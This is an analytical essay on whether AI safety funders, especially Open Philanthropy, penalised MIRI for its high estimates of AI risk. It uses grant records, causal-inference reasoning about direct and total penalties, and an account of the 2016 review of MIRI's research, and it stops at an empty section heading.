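# Separating research-quality judgments from risk-level judgments in AI safety funders' decisions

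## What do people infer from AI safety grant records, and why is it uncertain?

AI safety funders are the foundations and wealthy donors who pay for work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. There are few of them, and many research groups outside the AI companies depend on one or two. People in those groups disagree a great deal about how likely a catastrophe is. Some observers infer from grant records that funders reward moderate estimates of the risk and punish high ones. Their evidence is that an organisation with a very high estimate used to get large grants and then stopped getting them.

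The usual example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. One of its largest past funders was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. MIRI is an alarmed organisation, meaning that it states a high probability of AI catastrophe and has little confidence that standard safety methods will prevent it. In the write-up of its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, Open Philanthropy remarked that MIRI seemed to assign "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents" and to be pessimistic about general safety measures.

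Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, makes this charge most directly in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He wrote that Open Philanthropy, and much of the effective altruism movement around it (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), had mistaken beliefs about when powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". He was referring to two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. Ajeya Cotra's, from 2020, put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away, and Joe Carlsmith's put the risk from power-seeking AI at roughly 5%. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the organization's view, and that MIRI should address their premises if it wanted money.

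That account is one man's memory of a conversation, and it can be read more mildly. Most applicants have to persuade a funder on the funder's own assumptions. A funder who thinks the risk is 5% may find MIRI's research less worth funding without penalizing MIRI for its higher estimate.

Yudkowsky published the post to invite correction. He wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial funding before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and said internal debate at Open Philanthropy would not impress him. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group with Open Philanthropy funding, agreed that "thirty years and 10%" was a fair summary of the organisation's views around 2020. But he doubted that those views had much effect on technical grants, because people prefer to work on scenarios where danger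 is near and large, which are easier to influence. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, replied that he had spent significant time on what to do if only ten, five or three years remained. Another commenter had the sense that most of the safety money went to scenarios worse than the supposed house view.

All of this is evidence about which futures Open Philanthropy had in mind when it chose projects. It doesn't settle how the staff treated an applicant who thought catastrophe nearly certain, because a funder can spend most of its money on work about dangerous scenarios and still think poorly of the people most convinced those scenarios will happen.

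Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who later recommended AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his inside view since 2010 had been that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. His view after deferring to other people is more agnostic. He said he differed from Yudkowsky more over how confident one can reasonably be about poorly understood technology than over what one may say in polite company, and he wanted people who expect everyone to die to argue it loudly and repeatedly. This personal statement is little evidence about any particular grant, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high private estimate of the risk was enough to shut a person out.

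Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI and posts in his own name, also criticised Open Philanthropy when answering a question about what effective altruists had got wrong on AI. He still thinks the movement probably did more good than harm on AI risk.

The dispute matters beyond MIRI's budget because policymakers and the public get their estimates of AI risk partly from researchers whom these funders pay or might pay. If researchers believe that a high estimate will lose them funding, some will lower theirs, whether or not the belief is true, and readers can't tell which ones did. Yudkowsky thinks this happens, through some mix of funders selecting agreeable people and researchers knowing "where their bread is buttered". At least one Open Philanthropy staff member took the danger seriously. When the researcher from the Berkeley centre once asked for their opinion on a question,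 the staff member didn't give it because they didn't want grantees overfitting to it, which the researcher found frustrating.

It is hard to establish that anyone has actually shaded their conclusions to suit a funder. Yudkowsky's example was that a funder could hire "superforecasters" (people with strong records at predicting world events) who would give a 1% probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. A commenter took him to mean the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and pointed out that the superforecasters there gave that outcome at least 5%. They also expected the largest AI training runs of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's report had projected runs of $1 billion by 2025. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy by agreeing with it, their forecast would have been much closer to that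 projection.

Yudkowsky answered that a funder may want only disagreement it finds comfortable. He cited an essay contest in which, he wrote, Open Philanthropy gave all the prize money to arguments for later AI or lower risk. The commenter replied that the opposite was just as plausible, since forecasters more extreme than the funder would make the funder look moderate. Open Philanthropy itself warned against inferring its settled preferences from the list of winners, and added that it had not specifically funded the forecasting tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had therefore not hired the forecasters, but in December, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' future research. Yudkowsky conceded that he should give somewhat more weight to the more mundane explanation, that the superforecasters were honestly bad at predicting AI.

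### The funders and the grants

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for some years mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, most of it highly theoretical.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014 to global health, biosecurity, AI safety and other causes, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant to boost AI safety* (2025). Its staff evaluate and recommend grants, and donors pay for them. The main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was also a partner in the 2020 grant to MIRI.

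Two smaller funders often come up in the same arguments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its recent rounds have concentrated on making AI go well through technical safety work and policy, according to *Open Thread 428*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and makes comparatively small grants, often to individual researchers.

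Open Philanthropy's general-support grants to MIRI, meaning money that MIRI could spend as it saw fit, came to about $14.6 million.

| Year | Amount | Period | Stated basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | one year | staff chose a sum that would signal qualified support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | three years | a very positive outside review, and less worry about signalling too strong an endorsement |
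| 2019 | $2,652,500 | two years | aggregated judgments of a committee; includes money added that November |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | two years | aggregated judgments of the same committee |

The 2020 grant appears to be the last that Open Philanthropy made to MIRI. People who infer that Open Philanthropy punished MIRI's alarm about AI risk point to that ending, but they also need to explain the four years before it. Averaged over its term, the 2016 grant was worth $0.5 million a year, the 2017 grant $1.25 million and the 2020 grant nearly $3.9 million. The 2019 grant, which Open Philanthropy dates to February of that year, was added while the 2017 grant was still running. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI was already alarmed when it received the first grant, and the 2016 review even listed its unusual pessimism as a point in its favour, for the sake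 of intellectual diversity. If Open Philanthropy punished alarm, either it started late or something else outweighed the punishment for four years.

A field-wide shortage of money is unlikely to explain the ending. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* mentions a single grant of $160 million, Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety, which is about eleven times the table's total.

### Rival explanations

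An alarmed organisation can lose a grant, or never get one, for any of these reasons:

- The funder thinks the research is weak, which is a research-quality judgment about how competent, rigorous and productive the work is.
- The funder thinks the agenda would do little to reduce the risk even if it succeeded, a relevance judgment that depends partly on how the funder sees the risk.
- The organisation practises nondisclosure, keeping results private unless there is a reason to publish them, so that evaluators have little to evaluate.
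- It publishes little for ordinary reasons, such as slow progress or indifference to academic journals.
- The funder or the donor doesn't want the association, because of how the organisation behaves or how outsiders see it.
- The organisation has reserves and no good use for more money.
- The funder has too few staff to investigate the grant.
- The funder dislikes the alarm itself.

Critics allege only the last of these, though alarm may indirectly contribute to several of the others. For instance, people who think standard methods will fail tend to pick unusual agendas, and people who think AI progress is dangerous have a motive to keep their results private.

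Direct testimony supports the staffing explanation. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmaking capacity had held back its technical work over the preceding year or two, and said this was partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He also said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Neither remark was about MIRI. A long-standing grantee the staff already know needs less investigation than a newcomer, so limited capacity probably explains missing first grants better than lost renewals.

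### What the grant record leaves out

A grant database lists awards. To tell whether a funder penalises applicants for being alarmed about AI risk, a reader would also want to know who applied, how much they requested, whom the funder rejected and why. Funders publish very little of this.

Lists of awards leave out refusals, so they don't show how often each kind of applicant succeeded. In an invented example, alarmed organisations receive three grants in a year and moderate ones receive thirty, which looks lopsided. If a hundred moderate organisations applied, 30% of them succeeded. The alarmed organisations' success rate would be 60% if five applied but 7.5% if forty did. The critics would have a case worth answering if the rate were 7.5%.

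Organisations also decline to apply. Some don't need the money, and others want independence. The Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, avoided Open Philanthropy's money for a period because of conflicts of interest. One close observer of the field took this to mean that it had never received any, then acknowledged, in a discussion with Muehlhauser, that Open Philanthropy had funded it in 2022. Other organisations may not apply because they expect a refusal. If alarmed researchers conclude that Open Philanthropy will never fund them and stop applying, its grants will go to less alarmed researchers, and the next person to read the database will draw the same conclusion with more confidence. Yudkowsky writes that he did not engage much with Open Philanthropy because he considered it a lost cause. He meant arguing with it, not applying for grants, but the same discouragement could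 easily affect both.

The amount requested matters because a grant can be a partial refusal. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It disclosed on the grant page that it had considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, and had decided against it mainly because of strong reservations about the research. It thought a case could be made for any annual figure from nothing up to $1.5 million. Few grant pages include this much detail, and without it a reader could not tell whether MIRI had received what it needed or a third of it.

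Even the records of awards are incomplete. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant assumed that Open Philanthropy had not funded a set of AI forecasts commissioned by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley. The participant had searched the grants list for Steinhardt's name and university and found no matching grant. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasts, and guessed that it had paid the forecasting company directly. The participant decided to trust such searches less. Staff also make the opposite mistake. A colleague of Muehlhauser's, compiling examples of grantees who criticise AI companies, included two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded.

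Open Philanthropy explained its smallest grant to MIRI, made in 2016, at great length, but it hardly explained its largest, made in 2020 and about fifteen times the size. For the 2019 grant, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee's aggregated judgments had set the amount. It repeated this almost word for word for the 2020 grant. An aggregate of several people's judgments may have no single reason behind it; one member may have valued the research, another MIRI's influence on the field, and a third may have wanted to give nothing. Funders write such explanations for grants they make, so when a funder lets a grant lapse, an outsider usually has only a gap in the list of awards to interpret.

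## What would it mean for a funder to penalise alarm?

If a funder published every application it received, along with its decision and real reason for each, readers could calculate how much less often alarmed organisations won grants than others did. They might still disagree about whether the funder penalised alarm, because "penalise" can refer to two different complaints.

Suppose an organisation expects a catastrophe, concludes that standard safety methods are hopeless, and therefore works on something few other researchers think worthwhile. A funder rejects it because of that agenda. If the organisation had been less alarmed, it would have chosen different work and might well have got the money, so in that sense its alarm caused the rejection. But the funder would also have rejected a thoroughly optimistic organisation with the same agenda.

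### Direct and total penalties

The direct penalty is the funding an organisation loses because of its stated risk level alone, with its work and conduct held fixed. The total penalty is the funding it loses because of everything its alarm leads it to do, such as stating a high estimate, choosing an unusual agenda and keeping results secret. The organisation above suffered a total penalty but no direct one.

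In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second. An arrow straight from alarm to grant represents the direct penalty. An indirect route runs from alarm to agenda to grant, which makes the agenda a mediator, a step through which alarm affects funding. The total penalty is the combined effect of all routes from alarm to grant.

The diagram could also include founders' background, with one arrow to alarm and another to agenda. Perhaps people trained in philosophy and mathematical logic tend both to expect catastrophe and to like very abstract research. Background would then be a confounder, making alarm and refusals occur together even if alarm affected nothing else in the diagram.

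The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out the mathematics of these distinctions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), using discrimination in hiring as one example. He quotes a 1996 American court ruling that the question is whether an employer would have treated an employee of a different race the same way if "everything else had been the same". Replacing race with the stated probability of catastrophe gives a test for a direct penalty. A funder can pass this test even if alarm determined the applicant's agenda, just as an employer can pass it even if race affected the applicant's qualifications.

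Whether a funder penalises alarm may depend, though, on the level at which "everything else" is held fixed. Pearl imagines a drug that works only alongside aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only while on the drug. The drug has no effect if the patient's aspirin is held at its usual level of zero, but it works if the aspirin is fixed at a normal dose. Similarly, a funder might overlook alarm in a group whose conventional research it can easily check, but hold the same alarm against a group whose unusual research it has to take partly on trust.

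An alarmed organisation with agenda a has a chance F(1, a) of getting a grant, and would have a chance F(0, a) with the same agenda if it were not alarmed. The direct penalty for agenda a is F(0, a) − F(1, a), which can be zero for one agenda and large for another. The total penalty is F(0, a₀) − F(1, a₁), where a₁ is the agenda the organisation chose while alarmed and a₀ is the one it would have chosen if it were not alarmed.

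### The same gap with and without a penalty

Suppose 100 alarmed organisations and 100 others apply to a funder. Unusual agendas are held by 80% of the alarmed organisations and 20% of the others. The funder backs 60% of conventional agendas and 20% of unusual ones, whether or not the organisation is alarmed.

| | Alarmed organisations | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Apply with an unusual agenda | 80 | 20 |
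| Win a grant (20%) | 16 | 4 |
| Apply with a conventional agenda | 20 | 80 |
| Win a grant (60%) | 12 | 48 |
| All grants, per 100 applicants | 28 | 52 |

The alarmed organisations succeed 28% of the time and the others 52%, although the two groups do equally well within each type of agenda. How much of that 24-point gap is a penalty depends on why the organisations chose their agendas.

If alarm caused the choice of research, then without it the alarmed organisations would have chosen as the others did, and 52 of them would have won grants instead of 28. The total penalty is then the whole 24 points, and the direct penalty is zero. If the founders' background caused both the alarm and the choice, the alarmed organisations would have chosen the same research without the alarm, and 28 of them would still have won grants, so both penalties are zero.

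The truth could easily lie between these cases. If half of the alarmed organisations would have chosen unusual agendas anyway, 40 would have won grants without the alarm, so the total penalty would be 12 points.

The grant figures are identical in all three cases, so statistical analysis of them cannot show which case is real. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper on software for causal analysis, gives the example of an analyst who adjusts for a variable and gets a precise estimate of zero effect. That estimate is right if the variable is a confounder, but if the variable is a mediator, the true total effect is 10, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

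Information from outside the data, such as the order of events, can help. Open Philanthropy knew of MIRI writing in depth about the value alignment problem (how to give an AI the goals its makers intend) as early as 2001, about twelve years before MIRI took up full-time technical research. That is consistent with worry about AI leading to the agenda, but it doesn't rule out a confounder, since the founders' background came before both.

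Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are a real case with the same arithmetic. The university admitted about 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. The statisticians who investigated found no significant difference between the sexes within individual departments, but women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Choosing a department doesn't determine a person's sex, and it is hard to think of a background factor that would determine both, so department looks like a mediator between sex and admission. The funding case is harder to interpret because alarm is a belief, and beliefs have causes of their own.

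### When comparing like with like misleads

Comparing alarmed organisations only with others that have similar agendas, secrecy and output is the right approach if these features are confounders. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) explains that adjusting for a common cause removes bias, while adjusting for a mediator blocks part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. In the invented example, a comparison within agenda types would find no gap and miss a total penalty of 24 points.

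Such a comparison can also get the direct penalty wrong. The statistician William Kruskal objected that, in the Berkeley study, comparing men and women within a department could lead to false conclusions if some hidden factor affected both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

Secrecy could cause the same problem with funders. Suppose half of the alarmed organisations and half of the others have strong results, and the rest have weak ones. The alarmed organisations keep all their results private because they think AI progress is dangerous. The others keep only weak results private, because they are embarrassing. The funder reads everything in confidence and backs 60% of the organisations with strong results and 20% of those with weak results, whether or not they are alarmed, so it funds 40% of the alarmed organisations and 40% of the others.

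Among the secretive organisations, the alarmed ones still succeed 40% of the time, because half of them are strong, while the others succeed 20% of the time, because all of them are weak. An analyst who compared only these organisations would conclude that the funder favours alarm by 20 points. Worse, a funder who did cut every alarmed organisation's chance of success by 20 points would look neutral. Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises from adjusting for a consequence of the supposed cause (here, secrecy as a consequence of alarm) when that consequence shares another cause with the outcome (here, the strength of the results). It can affect even randomised trials, as *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out.

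An organisation's track record is another tempting thing to match on, and earlier funding decisions may have shaped it. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, tested the equivalent in hiring. They asked real hiring managers to rate three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs:

- Set A had distinctively white names and the work experience that white applicants would typically have.
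- Set B had distinctively Black names and the same experience as set A.
- Set C had distinctively Black names and less experience, in line with an earlier study that found employers less willing to advance equally qualified Black applicants.

The gap between A and B, which measures direct discrimination, was small and statistically insignificant. The managers rated C about a fifth of a standard deviation below A. Work experience accounted for nearly all of that difference, even though the researchers had told the managers about the earlier study and how the gap in experience arose. Something similar could happen to an alarmed organisation. If one funder rejects it out of dislike for its views, it hires fewer people and produces less, and a few years later a fair-minded evaluator finds that it has produced little.

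A total penalty does not by itself show that a funder deserves blame. Bohren and his co-authors discuss *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for internal transfers. The rule applied to everyone, but it disproportionately excluded Black employees, partly because of discrimination in schooling, and the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the jobs. A funder's reluctance to back unusual agendas would be open to the same complaint if the agenda did not affect how much good the money would do. Usually it has a large effect, and how large depends on the risk.

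### Why relevance depends on the risk

Two funders could agree that an agenda's researchers are excellent, that the agenda helps only if standard safety methods fail, and that it would then have a 2% chance of preventing the catastrophe. If one funder gives standard methods a 10% chance of failing, the agenda's overall chance of preventing the catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2%. If the other gives them a 90% chance of failing, it is 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8%. The agenda is then worth nine times as much to the more pessimistic funder, and no further review of the researchers' papers would bring the two closer.

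If a rival project costs the same and both funders give it a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe, the optimistic funder should fund the rival and the pessimistic funder should fund the unusual agenda. Each would switch if their estimate of failure crossed 50%. In a grant database, the optimist's decision would look like a low opinion of the unusual team, although the optimist thinks as highly of that team as anyone does.

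A funder can set the risk aside when judging the quality of research, but not when judging its relevance. The 2% applies only in worlds where standard methods fail, so a funder who compares it directly with the rival's 1% is treating that failure as certain.

Open Philanthropy made the two judgments separately when it reviewed MIRI in 2016, asking how relevant the agenda was and how much progress MIRI had made on it. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) again gives two reasons for keeping the first grant small. Open Philanthropy was unconvinced of the approach's value relative to other research directions, and it had difficulty evaluating the technical quality. Only the doubt about value depends on how likely standard methods are to fail.

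People inside one funder can disagree as much as the two imaginary ones. Open Philanthropy published the range of opinions among the judges of its 2023 essay contest. Assuming humanity developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, their probabilities of an existential catastrophe "due to loss of control over an AGI system" ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Such a catastrophe is not quite the same event as the failure of standard methods, but if the judges' figures are a rough guide to it, the agenda in the example would be worth 0.1% to the most optimistic judge and 1% to the most pessimistic. The funding decision could then depend heavily on which colleague handled the application, even before anyone considered the applicant's own estimate.

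### Disagreeing, discounting and punishing

Disagreeing with an applicant's very high risk estimate does not in itself penalise the applicant. In 2016, MIRI's unusual pessimism even counted in its favour.

A funder can also discount an agenda because of the disagreement, as the optimist in the calculation does. The lost funding is part of the total penalty for alarm if alarm led the applicant to that agenda, but the funder would discount the same plans just as much if they came from a quiet or cheerful applicant.

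A funder can also penalise the statement itself. Suppose two equally able teams submit identical proposals, except that one includes the sentence "we think catastrophe is 95% likely" and the other gives no number. A funder who merely disagrees with the estimate would give both teams the same answer. A funder who discounts the agenda would also treat them alike, though it may well reject both. Only a funder who imposes a direct penalty on the statement would treat the two proposals differently.

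A funder could penalise alarm without any ill will. Economists distinguish discrimination based on dislike of a group from discrimination that treats membership of the group as evidence about a person's abilities. Similarly, a funder could treat a 95% estimate as evidence of poor judgment. A grantmaker who shared Muehlhauser's doubts about confident claims on poorly understood technology might mark an applicant down for overconfidence and then record a low opinion of its research. This would formally be a research-quality judgment, but it would also be a direct penalty if the research itself was no worse.

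The test of the two proposals works less well for an organisation that mainly produces arguments about the risk, as MIRI did in its early years. Such an organisation can't change its estimate of the risk without changing much of its work. A funder who finds the arguments bad has to be free to say so, but an outsider will have trouble telling whether the funder dislikes the reasoning or the conclusion.

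An organisation's manner is easier to separate from its risk estimate, at least in principle. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reservations about MIRI included its "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating, which Open Philanthropy thought had put off mainstream AI researchers. That is a complaint about conduct, since an organisation can be polite or rude whatever level of risk it estimates. It would become a complaint about the estimate if the funder regarded any plain statement of a very high risk as undiplomatic.

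### Honest reporting and the field's mix of views

The direct penalty is the main threat to honest reporting, because researchers can escape it just by stating a lower risk estimate. They keep the same agenda, staff and private opinions, and get more money. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled a similar temptation inside firms. When supervisors evaluate work subjectively, workers have a reason to agree with their supervisors, and a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether so that workers stay honest.

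The discounting part of the total penalty may instead encourage researchers, if anything, to exaggerate the risk or switch to work the funder already values. If an applicant's agenda helps only when standard methods fail, claiming to be optimistic gains them nothing, since the funder still sees the agenda and now has even less reason to support it. They do gain by making the funder more pessimistic. Persuading the optimist in the example to raise their estimate from 10% to 30% would triple the agenda's value, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

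It is unclear how many people give in to such temptations. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on people who want to seem well informed, found that a large fraction of reports were truthful even when honesty was not the best strategy. Theory doesn't always predict conformity either. In Horner and Onuchic's model in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, a judge must choose between an expert and a quack, and the expert stays honest even though the judge favours more extreme claims. These results make it unsafe to assume that a direct penalty, if one exists, has corrupted most researchers' stated estimates. But a researcher with salaries to pay may be under more pressure than a volunteer in a laboratory.

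Merely expecting a penalty can also do damage. In another experiment by Bohren and co-authors, two companies paid participants for their effort, and one of them paid members of one group less for the same work. Participants who expected this put in less effort, so they also earned less from the other company, which treated both groups alike. Alarmed researchers who expect one funder to be hostile might likewise prepare fewer or weaker proposals, and then do badly with funders that are not hostile.

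The field's mix of views depends on the total penalty, and it can shift without anyone saying anything dishonest. In the invented example, alarmed organisations are half of the applicants but only 28 of the 80 winners, or 35%. If the winners reapply with the same agendas and the funder keeps the same success rates, the alarmed share falls to 26% after the second round. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a formal model to make a corresponding argument about science. They argued that industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any individual, when researchers use diverse methods and a merit-based system rewards them. A policymaker who surveyed the funded AI safety groups would get sincere answers from all of them and still underestimate how much alarm there was among the original applicants.

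The mix shifts just as far if a confounder produced the gap and nobody was penalised for alarm. Removing risk estimates from applications before reviewers saw them would end a direct penalty, provided the reviewers couldn't guess the estimates from the agenda, but it would not change the 28% or the 52%. To change those figures, the funder would have to back more agendas it considers unlikely to help. The intellectual diversity that Open Philanthropy valued in 2016 is one reason to do so.

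## How did Open Philanthropy judge MIRI in 2016 and 2017?

In 2012, four years before Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI money, Holden Karnofsky publicly advised against donating to it. MIRI was then called the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator whose staff later helped run Open Philanthropy. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute, so he wrote a long critique explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it.

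Karnofsky was more pessimistic than the institute about its proposed solution, and he did not complain that it was too pessimistic. The institute hoped to work out how to give a vastly superhuman AI a "Friendly" goal, meaning one reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute believed it had succeeded and switched the AI on, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He saw more promise in "tool" AI, which works out the options and displays them for people to act on, as Google Maps does with routes. He thought the institute was ignoring this alternative and encouraging people to build a more dangerous kind of AI.

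That was a severe relevance judgment, since it implied that the institute's work could increase the risk. It also depended on Karnofsky's confidence that tool AI would be safer. Someone who expected tool AI to be just as dangerous would have had less reason to criticize the institute.

Karnofsky also saw several traits in the organisation that he associated with ineffective ones, and thought withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. He knew this criticism might look personal, according to the extract in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, a post that broke his essay up for discussion. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this candour in the institute's favour.

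### What MIRI was studying

By 2016 MIRI had spent three years on a research programme called Agent Foundations. An agent here is an AI that chooses actions to pursue objectives. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the most tractable part of the programme as the search for an agent design that reliably pursues a given set of objectives, even in situations its programmers didn't foresee. MIRI called this "highly reliable agent design". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

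MIRI's work consisted of mathematics and logic, and much of it concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could in principle calculate but hasn't. For example, nobody knows the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰. Standard probability theory gives the true digit a probability of one and every other digit zero, because the answer follows from the definition of π. A sensible person who didn't know the answer would give each digit a probability of about one in ten. MIRI wanted a theory that would allow probabilities like these and still be consistent with logic.

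MIRI also studied reflection, or how a system can reason about systems like itself. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a sufficiently general logical system can't prove its own consistency, which seems to prevent the program from fully trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. MIRI looked for ways around this problem.

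Soares (2016), then MIRI's executive director, explained its strategy in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. Researchers would imagine designing a safe AI with unlimited resources, such as "a Jupiter-sized computer", and look for obstacles they could not overcome even in principle. He used logic because it was the best tool available for such problems, not because MIRI expected anyone to build advanced AI out of theorem provers. He doubted that humanity could make an advanced AI's reasoning reliable without a principled understanding of how it worked.

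### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, led the investigation of the 2016 grant. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, did much of the technical evaluation. Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work especially hard to assess, so it asked for five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. It also asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, so that the sample would show what an additional researcher might contribute. This also avoided older work that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have helped to write.

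The four advisers were AI researchers: Christiano, then at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christopher Olah at Google Brain and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews. Nobody outside reviewed the fifth item, a result called logical induction, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it and wrote their own reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance to safety. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

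Beckstead tried to keep judgments of research quality separate from judgments of relevance to AI risk. In an email that Soares reproduced, he said that the outside reviewers would judge the arguments, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for understanding reasoning, but not for reducing AI risk. Only the advisers would consider risk. They would separately assess how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merits, and how much it would help with AI risk to have more results like these.

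The advisers' form, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), had separate questions on whether the obstacle MIRI wanted to overcome was real and how much the paper would help if it was. An adviser could therefore dismiss the problem and still praise the solution, and one came close to doing so with the reflection paper.

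### Quality

Open Philanthropy judged the work overall to be technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It compared the combined output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and the advisers thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. The comparison covered only the five submitted items.

Beckstead had asked MIRI to predict the reviews. For each paper, Soares gave a probability that outside reviewers would rate it "good" rather than "meh", bad or incomprehensible.

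| Paper or result | Soares's probability of "good" | Outside reviewers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | very favourable |
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | neither reviewer impressed |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning | 8% | unfavourable, with doubts about the proofs |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | Open Philanthropy reports very mixed reviews, without separating outside reviewers from advisers |
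| Logical induction | none given | no outside review |

The reflection paper was the exception to the general verdict. Its outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and called the results an important milestone towards the formal analysis of systems that have some understanding of themselves.

The paper on asymptotic convergence, which concerned predictions about computations whose results are delayed, did worst. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in a day or two. Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct argument, and found gaps in the proofs. Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the result incorrect. He accepted that the proof was "a bit lax",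 and a colleague published clarifications.

These outside reviews are the best evidence that Open Philanthropy's low opinion of the research did not stem from its view of MIRI's alarm about AI risk. The reviewers had no reason to consider how likely a catastrophe was, and they criticized running times, missing literature and steps in proofs. They did know whose work they were reading, and MIRI's reputation could have influenced remarks such as one reviewer's comment that the MIRI researchers were clever but had "no real computer science sensibilities". That reviewer admitted to having read their other papers carelessly. But the reflection paper also came from MIRI, and its reviewer wanted the authors encouraged.

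MIRI had a different objection, that the reviewers were looking for the wrong thing. In comments written before the review, Yudkowsky argued that progress in AI safety mostly meant posing confused problems clearly, and that the best ideas would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years because their cores would be so simple. Soares agreed with reviewers who found the asymptotic convergence result easy, but he thought the interesting discovery was that the simplest methods for respecting logical relationships and for learning statistical patterns did not fit together, which no one could see from either paper alone. A donor who knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford similarly complained that year that the graduate-student comparison was unfair to people trying to found a field.

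The objection has some force, but the reviewers considered more than difficulty. One professor criticized how MIRI posed the problem, giving five reasons why Inductive Coherence's definition of good reasoning might be the wrong one. For instance, the definition guaranteed what a reasoner would eventually believe but not what it would believe after a short time, and a decision-maker has to use those early beliefs.

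Soares had also predicted that, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without more discussion than they had time for. If so, the bad reviews were weak evidence against MIRI. But discounting them would have left Open Philanthropy with little except MIRI's own word. It wrote that it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews beyond the long conversations it was already having. In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable and said that the two weaker papers had led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more significant.

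### Relevance

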